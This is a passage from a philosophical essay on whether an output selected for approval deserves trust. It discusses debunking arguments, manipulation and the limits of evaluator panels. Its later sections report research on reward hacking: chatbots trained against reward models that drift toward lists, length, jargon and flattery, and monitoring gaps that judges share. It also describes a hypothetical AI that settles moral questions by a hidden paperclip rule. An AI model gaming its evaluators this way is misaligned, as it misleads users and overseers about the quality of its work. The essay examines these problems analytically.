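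An opponent can fill some of these gaps. As Yudkowsky points out, courts rely on the idea that somebody has a motive to present each piece of evidence when there are two opposed sides, and experiments with AI debaters draw on the same idea. But Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is costly, each advocate may disclose less because others are disclosing, and adding advocates can leave their audience worse off.

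### Could the same process have argued the opposite?

Yudkowsky's two essays suggest that a reader who finds an argument convincing can ask whether the process behind it would have produced an equally convincing case for the opposite conclusion. The clever arguer would have made that case if box A's owner had paid more and the box had enough favourable signs. The curious inquirer wouldn't have, because she had no conclusion to defend.

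Suppose one advocate wants to convince the reader that the coin favours heads, another wants to convince her that it favours tails, and each may report three of the ten flips. If the coin really favours heads, the first advocate can find three heads 99.7% of the time, but the second can still find three tails 70% of the time. A reader who has heard only the first should be 59% confident that the coin favours heads. If the second also reports three tails, the two reports cancel out and her confidence should return to 50%. If he can't, it should rise to 99%. An argument for one side is much stronger evidence once someone has tried and failed to make an equally good one for the other.

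In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a closely related condition for knowledge, now known as the sensitivity condition. Someone knows a claim only if she wouldn't have believed it had it been false, using the same method of forming beliefs. The test differs slightly, because it changes the advocate's assignment and keeps the facts the same, while Nozick's condition does the reverse. With the coin, both give 70%, since the two biases mirror each other. They can give different results when one side has more material to work with. For example, a defence lawyer might easily raise doubts about any defendant's guilt, while a prosecutor could build a strong case only against the guilty.

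Nozick's condition also gives a yes-or-no answer where the reader needs a likelihood ratio. In the best-of-20 example, a false claim would still have produced a passing argument 64% of the time, so she can't claim to meet the condition. But the argument should still make her slightly more confident in the claim.

An argument that fails the test is weak evidence, but its failure doesn't suggest that the conclusion is false. If the clever arguer could have argued equally well for either box, the listener should go back to 50%, not conclude that the diamond is in box A. The test also matters little when the reader can check everything herself. Yudkowsky remarks that even if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is probably daytime. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* he also warns against dismissing unwelcome arguments because they were filtered. A reader annoyed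 by a contrary argument probably already knows her own side's best points, so she has no reason to assume that the advocate is hiding new ones in her favour.

The test is also easy to get wrong when the reader only imagines the opposing case. An argument that has just convinced her will make the alternatives look weak, and a poor case she makes up herself is little evidence of what a skilled advocate could have written. She would learn more by asking someone else to write the opposing case.

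Necessary truths cause a deeper problem for Nozick's condition. A true mathematical theorem couldn't have been false, so there is no possible situation where it is false and we can ask what the advocate would have said. On the standard treatment of counterfactuals, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so every belief in a true theorem satisfies the condition, including a lucky guess.

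A reader can judge an argument chosen for being convincing by asking how often the same procedure would have convinced them of similar claims that were false. Suppose a student has a chatbot write 20 proofs of a conjecture and keeps the one she finds most convincing. If this procedure would also convince her of 64% of similar conjectures that are false, the proof is worth little. If a program instead checks each step and accepts a false proof only once in a billion attempts, even the best of a million attempts would mislead her only about 0.1% of the time, so she needn't worry about how many there were.

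Her answer depends on which claims she counts as similar, but in mathematics she can at least find conjectures that somebody has refuted. Many philosophers think basic moral principles, like mathematical claims, are necessary if true. Someone checking how often a certain kind of moral argument misleads people would need a list of moral claims known to be false, and people disagree about what belongs on it.

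## Is judging an output by its origin a fallacy?

Logic textbooks define the genetic fallacy as accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. A reader who can't check an argument and instead asks how it reached her seems to be making this mistake. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), an article on the Blog of the APA, gives a well-known example. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and when Western countries later considered bans, the tobacco industry asked whether people wanted to follow the Nazis. Smoke harms bystanders regardless of who first banned smoking, so the Nazi precedent was no reason to reject the bans.

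*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives an example closer to selection for approval. A politician takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters wouldn't elect her otherwise. Klement says it would be fallacious to conclude that her position is wrong, and equally fallacious to conclude that it is right if she had taken it even though it hurt her campaign. Whether a cat is on a mat depends on the cat and the mat, not on whether a priest or a convict believes it is there.

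Klement still thinks that a belief's origin can be good evidence. If someone with good eyesight looks at a mat from a few feet away in broad daylight and concludes that a cat is on it, the way she formed that belief is an excellent reason to think it is true. Using a belief's origin to show that it is false is harder, because the process would have to be "anti-reliable", producing false beliefs much more often than true ones. Most bad processes are only unreliable. For example, someone who believes a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, will still be right about half the time.

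### Losing a reason to believe

Philosophers use the term "undermining defeater" for a fact that removes the support for a belief without counting against its truth. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely. If an adviser who is right 90% of the time tells her it is true, she should become 90% confident. If she then learns that he chose his answer by tossing a coin, she should go back to 50%. She should drop to 10% only if she learns that he is wrong 90% of the time.

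A reader who returns to the confidence she had before hearing a claim may still find it very unlikely. If a seller made up his claim that a certain herb cures arthritis, and she has no other reason to believe it, she should be about as confident in it as she would be for a herb picked at random. Very few herbs cure arthritis, so she should doubt the claim even though the seller's dishonesty isn't evidence against it.

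Klement describes a kind of argument that is especially open to this sort of challenge. He imagines being convinced that the 2004 Olympics will take place in Athens but not remembering how he learned it. He reasons that he probably read it somewhere reliable, since he doesn't form such beliefs at random, and concludes that it is probably true. He is treating his own belief as evidence, so a critic can fairly offer a better explanation of how he came to have it.

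A reader often reasons the same way about an output. An answer seems right to her, and she thinks the best explanation is that it is right and she can tell. If she learns that someone picked the answer because it would seem right to people like her, she has another explanation. Pointing this out isn't a fallacy, because her own argument already depended on why the answer seemed right.

How much the other explanation matters depends on how the output was selected. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers to a hard question are correct, and correct answers convince the reader 80% of the time and wrong ones 10%. An answer that convinces her is then 89% likely to be correct. If an app drafts 20 answers and shows her one at random from those that would convince her, that answer is still 89% likely to be correct.

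Now suppose the app picks one draft at random and rewrites its presentation until it convinces her. If it can do this with any answer, the one she sees is only 50% likely to be correct. If it succeeds with 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, the one she sees is 61% likely to be correct. In all these cases she could have known beforehand that whatever she saw would convince her. But correct answers are much more likely than wrong ones to reach her when the app only filters drafts, and equally likely when it can make any answer convincing.

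### Debunking arguments

Philosophers have studied this problem most closely in debates about evolution and morality. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) starts from the premise that natural selection strongly influenced what people value. For example, people almost everywhere think they have reason to protect their children and return favours, and creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants.

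Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitudes are. She asks realists how natural selection is related to these independent truths. If they say there is no relation, then values formed under its influence could match the truths only by luck, just as a boat bound for Bermuda but steered by the wind and tides could get there only by luck.

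A realist might answer that people can correct mistaken values by reflecting on them. Street replies that people can examine some value judgements only by relying on other value judgements, so if most of the original ones were mistaken, they are using mistaken judgements to assess mistaken judgements. A reader who rereads an approved output to see whether it deserved approval has a similar problem if she shares the evaluators' weaknesses.

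The realist can say instead that natural selection favoured people who grasped the truth about value. Street compares this with a simpler explanation, that judging one should return favours helped our ancestors by getting them to do so, much as a reflex gets a hand away from a hot surface. This explanation works whether or not the judgement is true. She takes the problem as a reason to reject realism rather than a reason for people to give up their values, a degree of scepticism she regards as far-fetched.

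Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of debunking arguments. If some process explains a person's belief, and that process is "off-track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth, then the belief is unjustified. Kahane stresses that this doesn't show the belief to be false, and that both sides of a dispute may hold their beliefs for debunkable reasons. He also criticizes how philosophers use evolutionary versions against particular moral views, since the same argument would count against nearly all moral views.

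The premise about explanation is hard to satisfy, because a debunking argument works only if the off-track influence leaves no room for a process that does track the truth. If Einstein had been a more talented musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Kahane also discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease gave Marx the idea, he may have later found good reasons for it and continued to believe it because of them.

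People may have approved of an output because it was correct. For example, raters who preferred one of twenty draft replies may have checked the facts in all twenty and found mistakes in the other nineteen. To debunk the winning reply, a critic has to explain what the raters were responding to and why it had nothing to do with the reply being right.

Kahane also considers the objection that people should ignore where Marx's ideas came from and examine his reasons. He answers that reasons eventually run out, especially on questions of value, and people then have to rely on intuition. If someone debunks the intuition, nothing may be left to examine. An output's origin therefore matters less for a proof, which a reader can check step by step, than for a story that makes a policy feel cruel.

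### Does quality explain why this output won?

The most direct reply to a debunking argument is that the process that produced the belief does track the truth. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, Wilkins and Griffiths defend common-sense beliefs this way, such as the belief that one has a body. Critics say natural selection rewards beliefs for being useful rather than true. Wilkins and Griffiths think this contrast is confused, and they use frogs to explain why.

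Some frogs signal to each other by waving a leg. The signal is quiet, which might help them avoid predators, and other frogs can see it where there is too much noise to hear a call. Biologists can ask which of these advantages natural selection favoured. Leg-waving evolved several times among frogs that live by noisy streams, so selection probably favoured the ability to signal through noise. But it makes no sense to ask whether selection favoured that ability or reproductive success, because these frogs reproduced more successfully by signalling through noise. In the same way, an animal with true beliefs about where the predators are leaves more descendants because its beliefs are true.

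The same confusion can affect the claim that a process selects for approval and not for quality. Every winning output got approval, so we need to ask which of its features earned it. Suppose a reply that gave the correct opening hours for a museum beat nineteen others. Its accuracy explains its approval if the raters looked up the hours and chose it because it was right, but not if they chose it because it sounded confident.

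Wilkins and Griffiths call an argument that connects true belief to evolutionary success a "Milvian bridge", after the battle of 312 that the Roman emperor Constantine supposedly won because his Christian beliefs were true. A bridge exists for a kind of belief if the facts those beliefs are about are related to their evolutionary success in a way that makes the beliefs reasonable to rely on. They argue that there is a bridge for common sense but not for religion, because the leading explanations of how religious belief evolved do not depend on whether it is true.

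They also describe an indirect bridge for science. Being right about quantum physics didn't help anyone's ancestors leave more children, but people can use common sense to check scientists' methods and data. Similarly, a rater who can't judge whether a program is correct may be able to judge whether its tests are good. Her approval is then some evidence that the program is correct, even though she understands very little of it.

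A selection process can favour truth or quality without perfect judgement. Wilkins and Griffiths point out that forming true beliefs takes energy and time, so natural selection favours animals that get as much relevant truth as those limits allow. A rater with two minutes per answer will rely on shortcuts, but her approval can still track quality fairly well.

They also discuss people's unrealistically positive views of themselves, which seem to be an exception. They argue that such biases could only have evolved in creatures whose beliefs were mostly accurate. Flattery may depend on accuracy in a similar way. If people paid compliments at random, nobody would be pleased to get one. An output that wins approval by flattering its readers therefore exploits a habit of belief that is reasonable in most other cases.

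For approval, the answer will usually be a matter of degree, because most winning scores result partly from quality and partly from error. A bridge that holds for most outputs can also fail for the one that won. In the earlier pool with rare marketing outputs, quality explains the high scores of nearly all the good candidates, but it has nothing to do with why a marketing output wins. To decide whether to trust the winner, a reader needs to know why that particular output won.

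### Building a theory to fit the evidence

Philosophers of science have a similar disagreement about whether data support a theory more when a scientist used the theory to predict the data than when she adjusted it to fit. Philosophers call the adjusted fit "accommodation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the disagreement to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell gave successful predictions special weight and John Stuart Mill thought they impressed only the ignorant.

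Patrick Maher's thought experiment makes Whewell's view attractive. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results before anyone flips the coin, including heads for the hundredth, and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would take the second person's forecast much more seriously. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so even if only one person in a billion could foresee coin flips, the odds that the second person is one of them are more than 10²⁰ to 1.

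Roger White (2003) compares a scientist to an archer. If a scientist designed her theory to fit the data, that explains why it fits. If she didn't, the fit is evidence that her way of choosing theories is well aimed at the truth. The same reasoning applies to a judge's approval. If a writer who knew nothing about the judges' tastes wins a competition, her success suggests that she is good at something they value. If she rewrote her essay after each of fifty trial readings by the same judges, that process explains why they liked it.

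Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a problem only when a scientist fails to guard against fitting the noise in her data. Hirotugu Akaike's formula for estimating how well a model will predict new data allows for this risk by subtracting the number of adjustable parameters from the log probability of the data under the model's best-fitting version. A straight line with two parameters and a log probability of −20 scores −22. A curve with nine parameters might fit better, at −15, but it would score −24, so the line should predict better.

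The encyclopedia describes Hitchcock and Sober's two imaginary scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny bases her theory on some of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before constructing hers. If both propose the same theory, or if we can work out and compare their theories' Akaike scores, how they arrived at their theories makes no further difference. If we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists constructed them, Penny's successful predictions are a reason to prefer hers.

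Readers of persuasive writing are usually closer to the case where nobody can compute a score, because an essay has no list of adjustable parameters and nobody can say how many of its phrases the writer tuned to the judges. How she wrote it is then a useful clue, though it doesn't always favour prediction over accommodation. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that data are less likely to be fabricated or manipulated if the scientist fitted her theory to them afterwards. Likewise, a company that has publicly predicted that customers will love its product has a motive to rig its customer survey.

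Some philosophers have gone further and claimed that data never support a theory built to fit them, because the theory was going to fit no matter what. Deborah Mayo pointed out that "no matter what" could mean whatever the data are, or whether or not the theory is true. Suppose a teacher calculates the average of her students' exam scores and proposes that the average is that number. Her method would have given her a hypothesis that fitted the scores whatever they were, but the hypothesis wouldn't have fitted them if it were false.

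The case for suspecting selection can go wrong in the same way. A process that selects for approval would have delivered whatever won approval, but that doesn't mean it would have delivered this output whether or not it was good. If the evaluators reject every calculation with an arithmetical mistake, a bad calculation won't get through, even though the process selects only for their approval.

### Two identical outputs

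Suppose an engineer spends a month inspecting a bridge and writes a page explaining why it is safe. A company that has never looked at the bridge uses a system to write thousands of pages about it and tests them on local residents. By coincidence, the page residents like best matches the engineer's word for word.

A resident who has seen only the company's page might be 60% confident that the bridge is safe, while someone who has read the engineer's page might be 95% confident. If the resident learns about both pages, she should be equally confident in each, because they make the same claims about the same bridge. Her confidence should be about 95%, because the engineer's inspection supports those claims no matter who printed them or how many copies there are.

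The pages can still differ. If both include the sentence "I inspected the bridge myself", it is true on the engineer's page and false on the company's. The resident should also believe the engineer if the two sources later disagree about a second bridge. Similarly, the two coin forecasters agree about the hundredth flip, but anyone who wanted to know the next flip would ask the one who had predicted the earlier flips.

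The claim that selection for approval makes the company's page suspect has two readings. On the evidential reading, the page's origin is a clue to faults that a reader might miss. On the constitutive reading, the selection process itself makes the page adversarial, whether or not it has faults. Goodfellow's definition of adversarial inputs doesn't require an actual mistake either, but it depends on intent rather than selection.

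Philosophers of science make a similar distinction. "Weak" predictivists think prediction matters because it is a sign of something else, such as a theory that doesn't overfit. "Strong" predictivists think prediction is better in itself. White says the weak view isn't controversial. He calls his own view strong because he thinks even a fully informed scientist would learn something from a successful prediction. But she would be learning how reliable her methods are, so even on his view a prediction matters as evidence.

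The two readings differ when an approved output turns out to be true and well argued. Suppose three more engineers check every sentence on the company's page and confirm that the bridge is safe. On the evidential reading, the resident was right to be suspicious before they checked but has no reason to be suspicious now. Given their findings, the page's origin provides no further evidence about its quality, much as a score could make origin uninformative in the earlier models.

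On the constitutive reading, the page is still adversarial. If that means the resident should still doubt the page, she would be wrong to follow this reading, because she would avoid a bridge she knows is safe. Someone who holds this reading therefore has to mean something else by "adversarial". The most promising option is to mean that the company has treated its readers badly, which can be true even if they should believe everything on the page.

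### Influence that ignores reasons

Some recent accounts of manipulation support this version of the constitutive reading. The philosopher Moti Gorin argued in 2014, against a common assumption, that a manipulator need not deceive his victim or interfere with her reasoning, and that someone can manipulate by giving good arguments. Gorin counts this as manipulation because the manipulator's way of influencing people isn't guided by whether there are good reasons for what he wants them to think or do.

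Michael Klenk, who works on the ethics of technology, has a similar account. On his view, a manipulator wants someone to think, feel or do something, and doesn't care whether his method shows her the reasons for it. Suppose a salesman has a speech about safety and another about prestige, and uses whichever sells more cars. If the safety speech sells more and happens to be accurate, his customers hear good reasons, but he would have talked about prestige if that had sold more.

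A teacher who tries several explanations and keeps the one that convinces most of her students also selects for approval. If she first checks that the explanation is correct and wants her students to understand why, she isn't manipulating them. Klenk's account can therefore distinguish her from the salesman even though both keep what works.

Harry Frankfurt described the same kind of indifference in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to pay attention to the truth, because he wants to lead people away from it. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, as long as it serves his purpose, so he may well say true things. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy of the real thing, so its fault lies in how it was made.

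Frankfurt's comparison fits the two pages about the bridge, but it supports only part of the constitutive reading. A banknote's history determines whether it is genuine because only certain institutions may issue banknotes, whereas the truth of a sentence about a bridge doesn't depend on where the sentence came from. The company has counterfeited an expert's assurance. A page that confidently explains why a bridge is safe normally implies that someone who knows about bridges is prepared to vouch for it, and nobody at the company was. Residents who relied on that assurance have a complaint, even though the bridge is safe.

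This also fits the earlier example of evaluation-child, who does his homework only because his mother would rate it highly. His sums can all be correct, and a teacher marking them then has no reason to deduct points. His mother has more reason to worry, because she takes the homework as a sign of what he cares about.

### Can a search be indifferent?

These accounts are about people, who can care about reasons and sometimes don't. A search for the highest-rated page has no attitude to truth, but that isn't enough to make it a bullshitter, because a stone has no attitude to truth either. If manipulation requires an agent who wants something, a search can't manipulate anyone, and the outputs it finds aren't adversarial in this sense.

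One response attributes the indifference to whoever set up the search, which gives up the claim that an output can be adversarial because of its selection alone. The attribution seems right for the company with the bridge. But suppose a second company runs exactly the same search because it sincerely believes that residents are good judges of bridges, and gets the same page. The second company may be foolish, but it isn't indifferent to the truth. Since the two companies used the same process and differed in what they intended, the process can't be what makes the first company's page adversarial.

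Another response defines indifference without mentioning attitudes. A process could count as indifferent if it would have selected the same output, or one just as appealing, whether or not the output was good. This definition covers a search, but also things people don't regard as manipulative. Natural selection shaped babies' faces and cries partly by their effect on adults. If adults would find a baby's face just as appealing whether or not the baby needed anything, the face would count as manipulative under this definition.

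Real selection processes also depend on quality to varying degrees. If indifference means a weak connection between being good and being selected, then calling an output adversarial only describes how well the selection process tracks quality. The evidential reading already covers this, so the constitutive reading adds nothing under this definition.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth. They argue that ChatGPT's outputs are at least soft bullshit, because the system produces text that resembles human writing without concern for whether it is true. Whether they are also hard bullshit depends on whether such a system can have intentions.

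Soft bullshit avoids the problem about intentions, but it covers a chatbot's correct answers as well as its mistakes. A user who asks for the capital of France gets soft bullshit even when the answer is Paris, so the label can't help her decide which answers to believe. The label also fits less well when developers train a model on mathematical problems and reward only answers that a program has confirmed. That training makes the model's outputs depend on the truth, even if nothing in the model cares about it.

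Klenk has also applied his account to generative AI, and treats manipulation there largely as a question about how people design the systems. This places responsibility on people, who can bear it. A developer who keeps the answers users like best, without caring why they like them, is indifferent in Klenk's sense. A developer who keeps the same answers because she thinks users like correct ones isn't indifferent, but she is assuming that those answers won because they were correct. Testing that assumption requires a way to recognise correct answers that doesn't depend on whether users like them.

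## Can approval and quality be told apart where no independent standard exists?

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer about the capital of France can check an atlas, but someone who doubts that the best-rated of twenty wedding speeches is really the best has no similar reference. A critic of the thesis can argue that, on questions of taste, value and policy, being good may consist in winning people's approval under suitable conditions, for example when they have read carefully and know the facts. Selecting for approval would then be selecting for quality. U and V would be the same quantity, so there would be no gap between them to be suspicious of.

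This collapse objection goes further than saying that people mostly approve of good things, which still treats approval and quality as separate. Its force depends on the words "on suitable terms". If any approval makes a speech good, then guests who cheer because they are drunk can't be wrong about it, which few people believe. If only approval on suitable terms counts, a process that selects for hurried or ill-informed approval can still go wrong. But anyone who criticizes the process on those grounds has to say which terms are suitable without appealing to which outputs are really good.

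### Ten reviewers

One proposed way to tell approval from quality is to compare the approval a process selected for with approval it didn't select for. Machine learning researchers detect overfitting in the same way, by testing a system on examples they kept out of its training.

Suppose a publisher has 100 drafts and ten reviewers drawn at random from its readers. Five reviewers score every draft, and the publisher shows the draft with the highest average score to the other five. A draft's general appeal is the average score that all the publisher's readers would give it. Suppose this appeal follows a standard bell curve across drafts. Each reviewer's score also includes a personal reaction with a standard deviation of about 2.24, so the average of five reactions has a standard deviation of one.

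The arithmetic is then the same as for the best of 100 in the earlier table. The winning draft scores 3.55 on average with the five reviewers who chose it and 1.77 with the other five, so half of its score came from the particular tastes of the reviewers who chose it.

This answers the crudest version of the collapse objection. The optimizer's curse applies even if quality is nothing more than what readers in general approve of. Five readers are only a sample, and if a process selects outputs for their approval, that approval will overstate how much other readers approve.

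However, a drop in one draft's score is weak evidence. About one unselected draft in ten would lose 1.77 points or more between the two groups by chance, so the publisher needs to average the drop over many winners. It also has to draw both groups from the same pool of readers. If five poets choose a text and five commuters dislike it, the drop may show only that poets and commuters have different tastes.

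Keeping some reviewers for the check also lowered the winner's average general appeal. It would have been 2.05 instead of 1.77 if the publisher had used all ten reviewers to choose, but then nobody would have been left to test the winner.

The average drop over many texts measures how far the selection process favours the reviewers it used. A verdict on one text, however, relies on how five later readers judge its content.

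### When all ten share a weakness

Suppose instead that the reviewers have identical tastes. The winner of 100 drafts then scores 2.51 with both groups, with no drop. The publisher has done well if the reviewers all like clear reasoning, but if they all like being told that they are unusually perceptive, the publisher has chosen the most flattering draft and the second five reviewers still score it just as highly.

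No statistical treatment of the scores can separate these cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a short proof. Write reviewer j's score as quality q plus an error e_j. For any amount h, which can differ from text to text,

q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j − h).

Suppose each reviewer's score is the text's quality plus that reviewer's error. If the quality were higher by some amount and every reviewer's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. High scores for a flattering draft are therefore consistent with the draft being excellent, but also with it being poor and every reviewer overrating it. Disagreement among reviewers is evidence only of errors they don't share. To detect the errors they do share, a publisher needs evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about how its members go wrong.

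A defender of the collapse objection will say that this proves her point. If every reader would like the flattering draft under any conditions, she sees no reason to call their liking a weakness. The publisher could answer that readers would withdraw their approval if they noticed the flattery. That claim is about approval under different conditions, and the publisher can test it by pointing out the flattery to some of them.

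### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

How often a held-out judge would miss a fault depends on how much judges have in common. Researchers have measured this for reward models and chatbots acting as judges, and found both drops in score under held-out judges and weaknesses that judges share.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random starting points and the sample of text they saw. They turned each into five reward models, using human preference data for two of their tasks. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary examples. When one reward model picked the best of several outputs, reward models built from a different language model rated that output significantly lower than the first had. Reward models built from the same language model rated it higher than those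 did, which partly hid the drop.

The researchers then trained chatbots against groups of five reward models and found five habits that every member of a group rewarded. In one task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data were lists. After training, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length. The group's scores did not reveal these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues noticed them by counting lists and measuring length, which are tests of content.

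More recent judges come from different companies, but that doesn't make their errors independent. The usual measure is the effective number of votes. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives about 2.2 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Ten human labels were worth roughly four to six effective votes, so people were more independent than the models, though far from fully independent.

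"Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators. Kohli accepts that on ambiguous items this majority may reflect a preference rather than a correct answer. A mistake that most annotators shared would have counted as correct.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies made little difference, since errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. A publisher that chose its text with one leading model might therefore learn more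 about that model's peculiarities from weaker judges, provided it used enough of them to make up for their lower accuracy.

Some weaknesses probably come from the judges' training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and chatbot judges favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time. It also reports that, across several such features, including jargon and vagueness, their preferences conflicted with those of most people in 39.4% of comparisons. Human reviewers would have exposed these preferences, but another reward model might have shared them.

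All these studies needed a reference answer or a human majority to identify errors. On questions without one, the result can depend on which held-out judge is chosen. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where one model tended to mark up outputs that the other marked down. Afrin and Shihab also show that random error in a single held-out judge is indistinguishable from an error shared by all the original judges. The remedy is to add a second held-out judge whose errors are unrelated to the first's. They think this remedy is most credible when one of the two judges is an exact checking procedure, but no such procedure exists for questions of taste.

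Developers have partly worked around this by watching how the gap between two judges' scores changes. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a training judge and a stronger judge from another family both grade a chatbot's answers every 20 training steps, and a widening gap counts as a sign that the chatbot is fitting its answers to the training judge. If one judge always scores half a point higher, the gap stays constant and raises no false alarm. But if both judges reward jargon, their scores rise together as the chatbot uses more of it, and the gap stays small.

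For the same reason, some researchers limit what they claim for their panels. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a criterion as met only if three leading models from different companies agree, and treats their verdict as a stronger reference, "not ground truth". *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of creative-writing judges, cautions that agreement between evaluators wouldn't establish human quality or its decline.

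Gains from training with one evaluator sometimes hold up under others. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes writing models trained with an AI critic. Three other AI evaluators also rated these models above the ones they started from. Four human experts, who didn't know which model had written what, scored the larger of the trained models at 0.741 and a bigger competing model at 0.684. This is good evidence that the critic's peculiarities don't explain the gains, but weaker evidence against a fault that the critic, the other evaluators and the experts would all overlook.

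### The same people later

A reader's later judgment can also serve as a held-out review of the first. A song that wins a vote on first hearing may be tiresome by the tenth, and a voter may regret supporting a policy once she has lived with it. Asking reviewers again later can reveal weaknesses in judgment that all ten share, as long as those weaknesses wear off with time.

Some approval doesn't drop over time, because the selection can change the people judging. *value capture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a person who uses a simple measure as a stand-in for what she values can start to value the measure itself. A forum user might begin by treating upvotes as a rough sign of good writing and end up wanting the upvotes themselves. If a newspaper selects headlines for clicks over many years, its readers may come to like that style, and their later approval won't drop.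 That approval shouldn't count as confirmation that the headlines are good, because the process being tested has shaped the readers' taste.

Even a clear drop in approval doesn't settle which judgment to trust. If someone laughs at a joke in the evening and disapproves of it the next morning, the later judgment isn't better just because it is later. She may have thought about the joke more, or she may only have a headache. Any suspicion of the first judgment has to rest on a difference in conditions, such as knowing more or being under less pressure the second time. The test is then the reader's later judgment, and the selection process serves only as a reason to ask for it.

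### Comparing several models of what people value

Another reply is to give up the idea of a single true V. Charlie Steiner takes this view in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five essays on AI systems that learn human values. He argues that nobody has a complete set of values inside her for a system to find. To work out what a person wants, an observer has to decide which of her actions were mistakes, what to do when her wishes conflict, and how to extend them to situations she has never faced. Reasonable observers can make these decisions differently and end up with different models of her.

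Reward models give a small example of how ratings alone can fail to show what raters value. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models trained on identical preference data still differed in their values depending on whether they had started from Llama or Gemma, two families of language models.

Steiner proposes restating Goodhart's law as a comparison between one model of a person's values and other reasonable models, rather than between a measure and her true values. These models mostly agree in familiar situations, but selecting hard for a high score on one of them tends to lead to unfamiliar situations, where they don't.

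Steiner imagines predicting someone's ideal meal with ten models of her taste in food. Nine rate a strange dish at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000. Suppose all ten rate an ordinary dinner at 7. If one of the models were true and she didn't know which, she should arguably average them, and the strange dish would win with an average of 101.8. Steiner thinks most people would prefer to give more weight to the pessimistic models and choose something the models agree on. He adds that he wouldn't trust his own evaluation of a situation chosen specifically to make his evaluations strange.

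A commenter objected that these difficulties show only that a person's true values would be hard to find, not that she has none. Steiner replied that he was mainly arguing against the assumption that people have a single consistent scale of value against which to check the results. His version of the law can be used whether or not true values exist.

Steiner's comparison can show that two models of a person's values disagree, however, but not which one is wrong. Suppose the two models follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.8. The best of 100 options according to the first model scores 2.51 on that model and 2.01 on the second. Selecting by the second model instead reverses the figures, so the gap is the same either way. And if every reasonable model approves of the flattering draft, the comparison won't reveal a problem. Someone who thinks a whole society can be mistaken about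 what matters will want more than this, although a model of people's values can include their own views about how they ought to correct themselves.

For a single output, the comparison is again a test of content, performed by several models. But Steiner also gives an example where the fault can only be in the selection. An AI system settles every evenly balanced moral question by choosing whichever answer leads to the most paperclips. Each answer is defensible on its own because the considerations were balanced, but the rule for choosing them is objectionable, and nobody could discover it by examining one answer.

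Steiner explains such cases by saying that people have preferences about how a system should interpret them and resolve their conflicts, as well as about what it should recommend. A person may be unable to tell from a plan whether the system respected those preferences, so she has reason to ask where the plan came from. A defender of the collapse objection can reply that the account still depends on approval, now of the process, since a good process is one that people approve of. Steiner accepts that his account refers to itself in this way. The charge still has content, because people can approve of an output and disapprove of the process that chose it. For example, they might accept each of the paperclip system's answers and still refuse to use the system.

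### Does the process respond to reasons?

The accounts of manipulation as indifference suggest asking only whether the selection process responds to reasons. Suppose a city wants a plan for a piece of empty land. One consultant tests slogans for a hundred plans and recommends the plan whose slogan residents like best. Another circulates the plans, collects objections and drops any plan whose supporters can't answer them. If an engineer discovers that the land floods every spring, the second consultant will probably change the recommendation, but the first won't unless a slogan mentions the flooding.

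An investigator can run this test without knowing which plan is best. They can add a relevant fact and see whether the outcome changes, or alter something irrelevant and see whether the outcome stays the same. Kohli's judges failed a simple test of the second kind: when they compared two answers, all nine still showed some preference for the one labelled A, despite instructions to avoid such a bias. This preference is a fault on almost any view of what makes an essay good, because no one would defend an essay by saying it came first.

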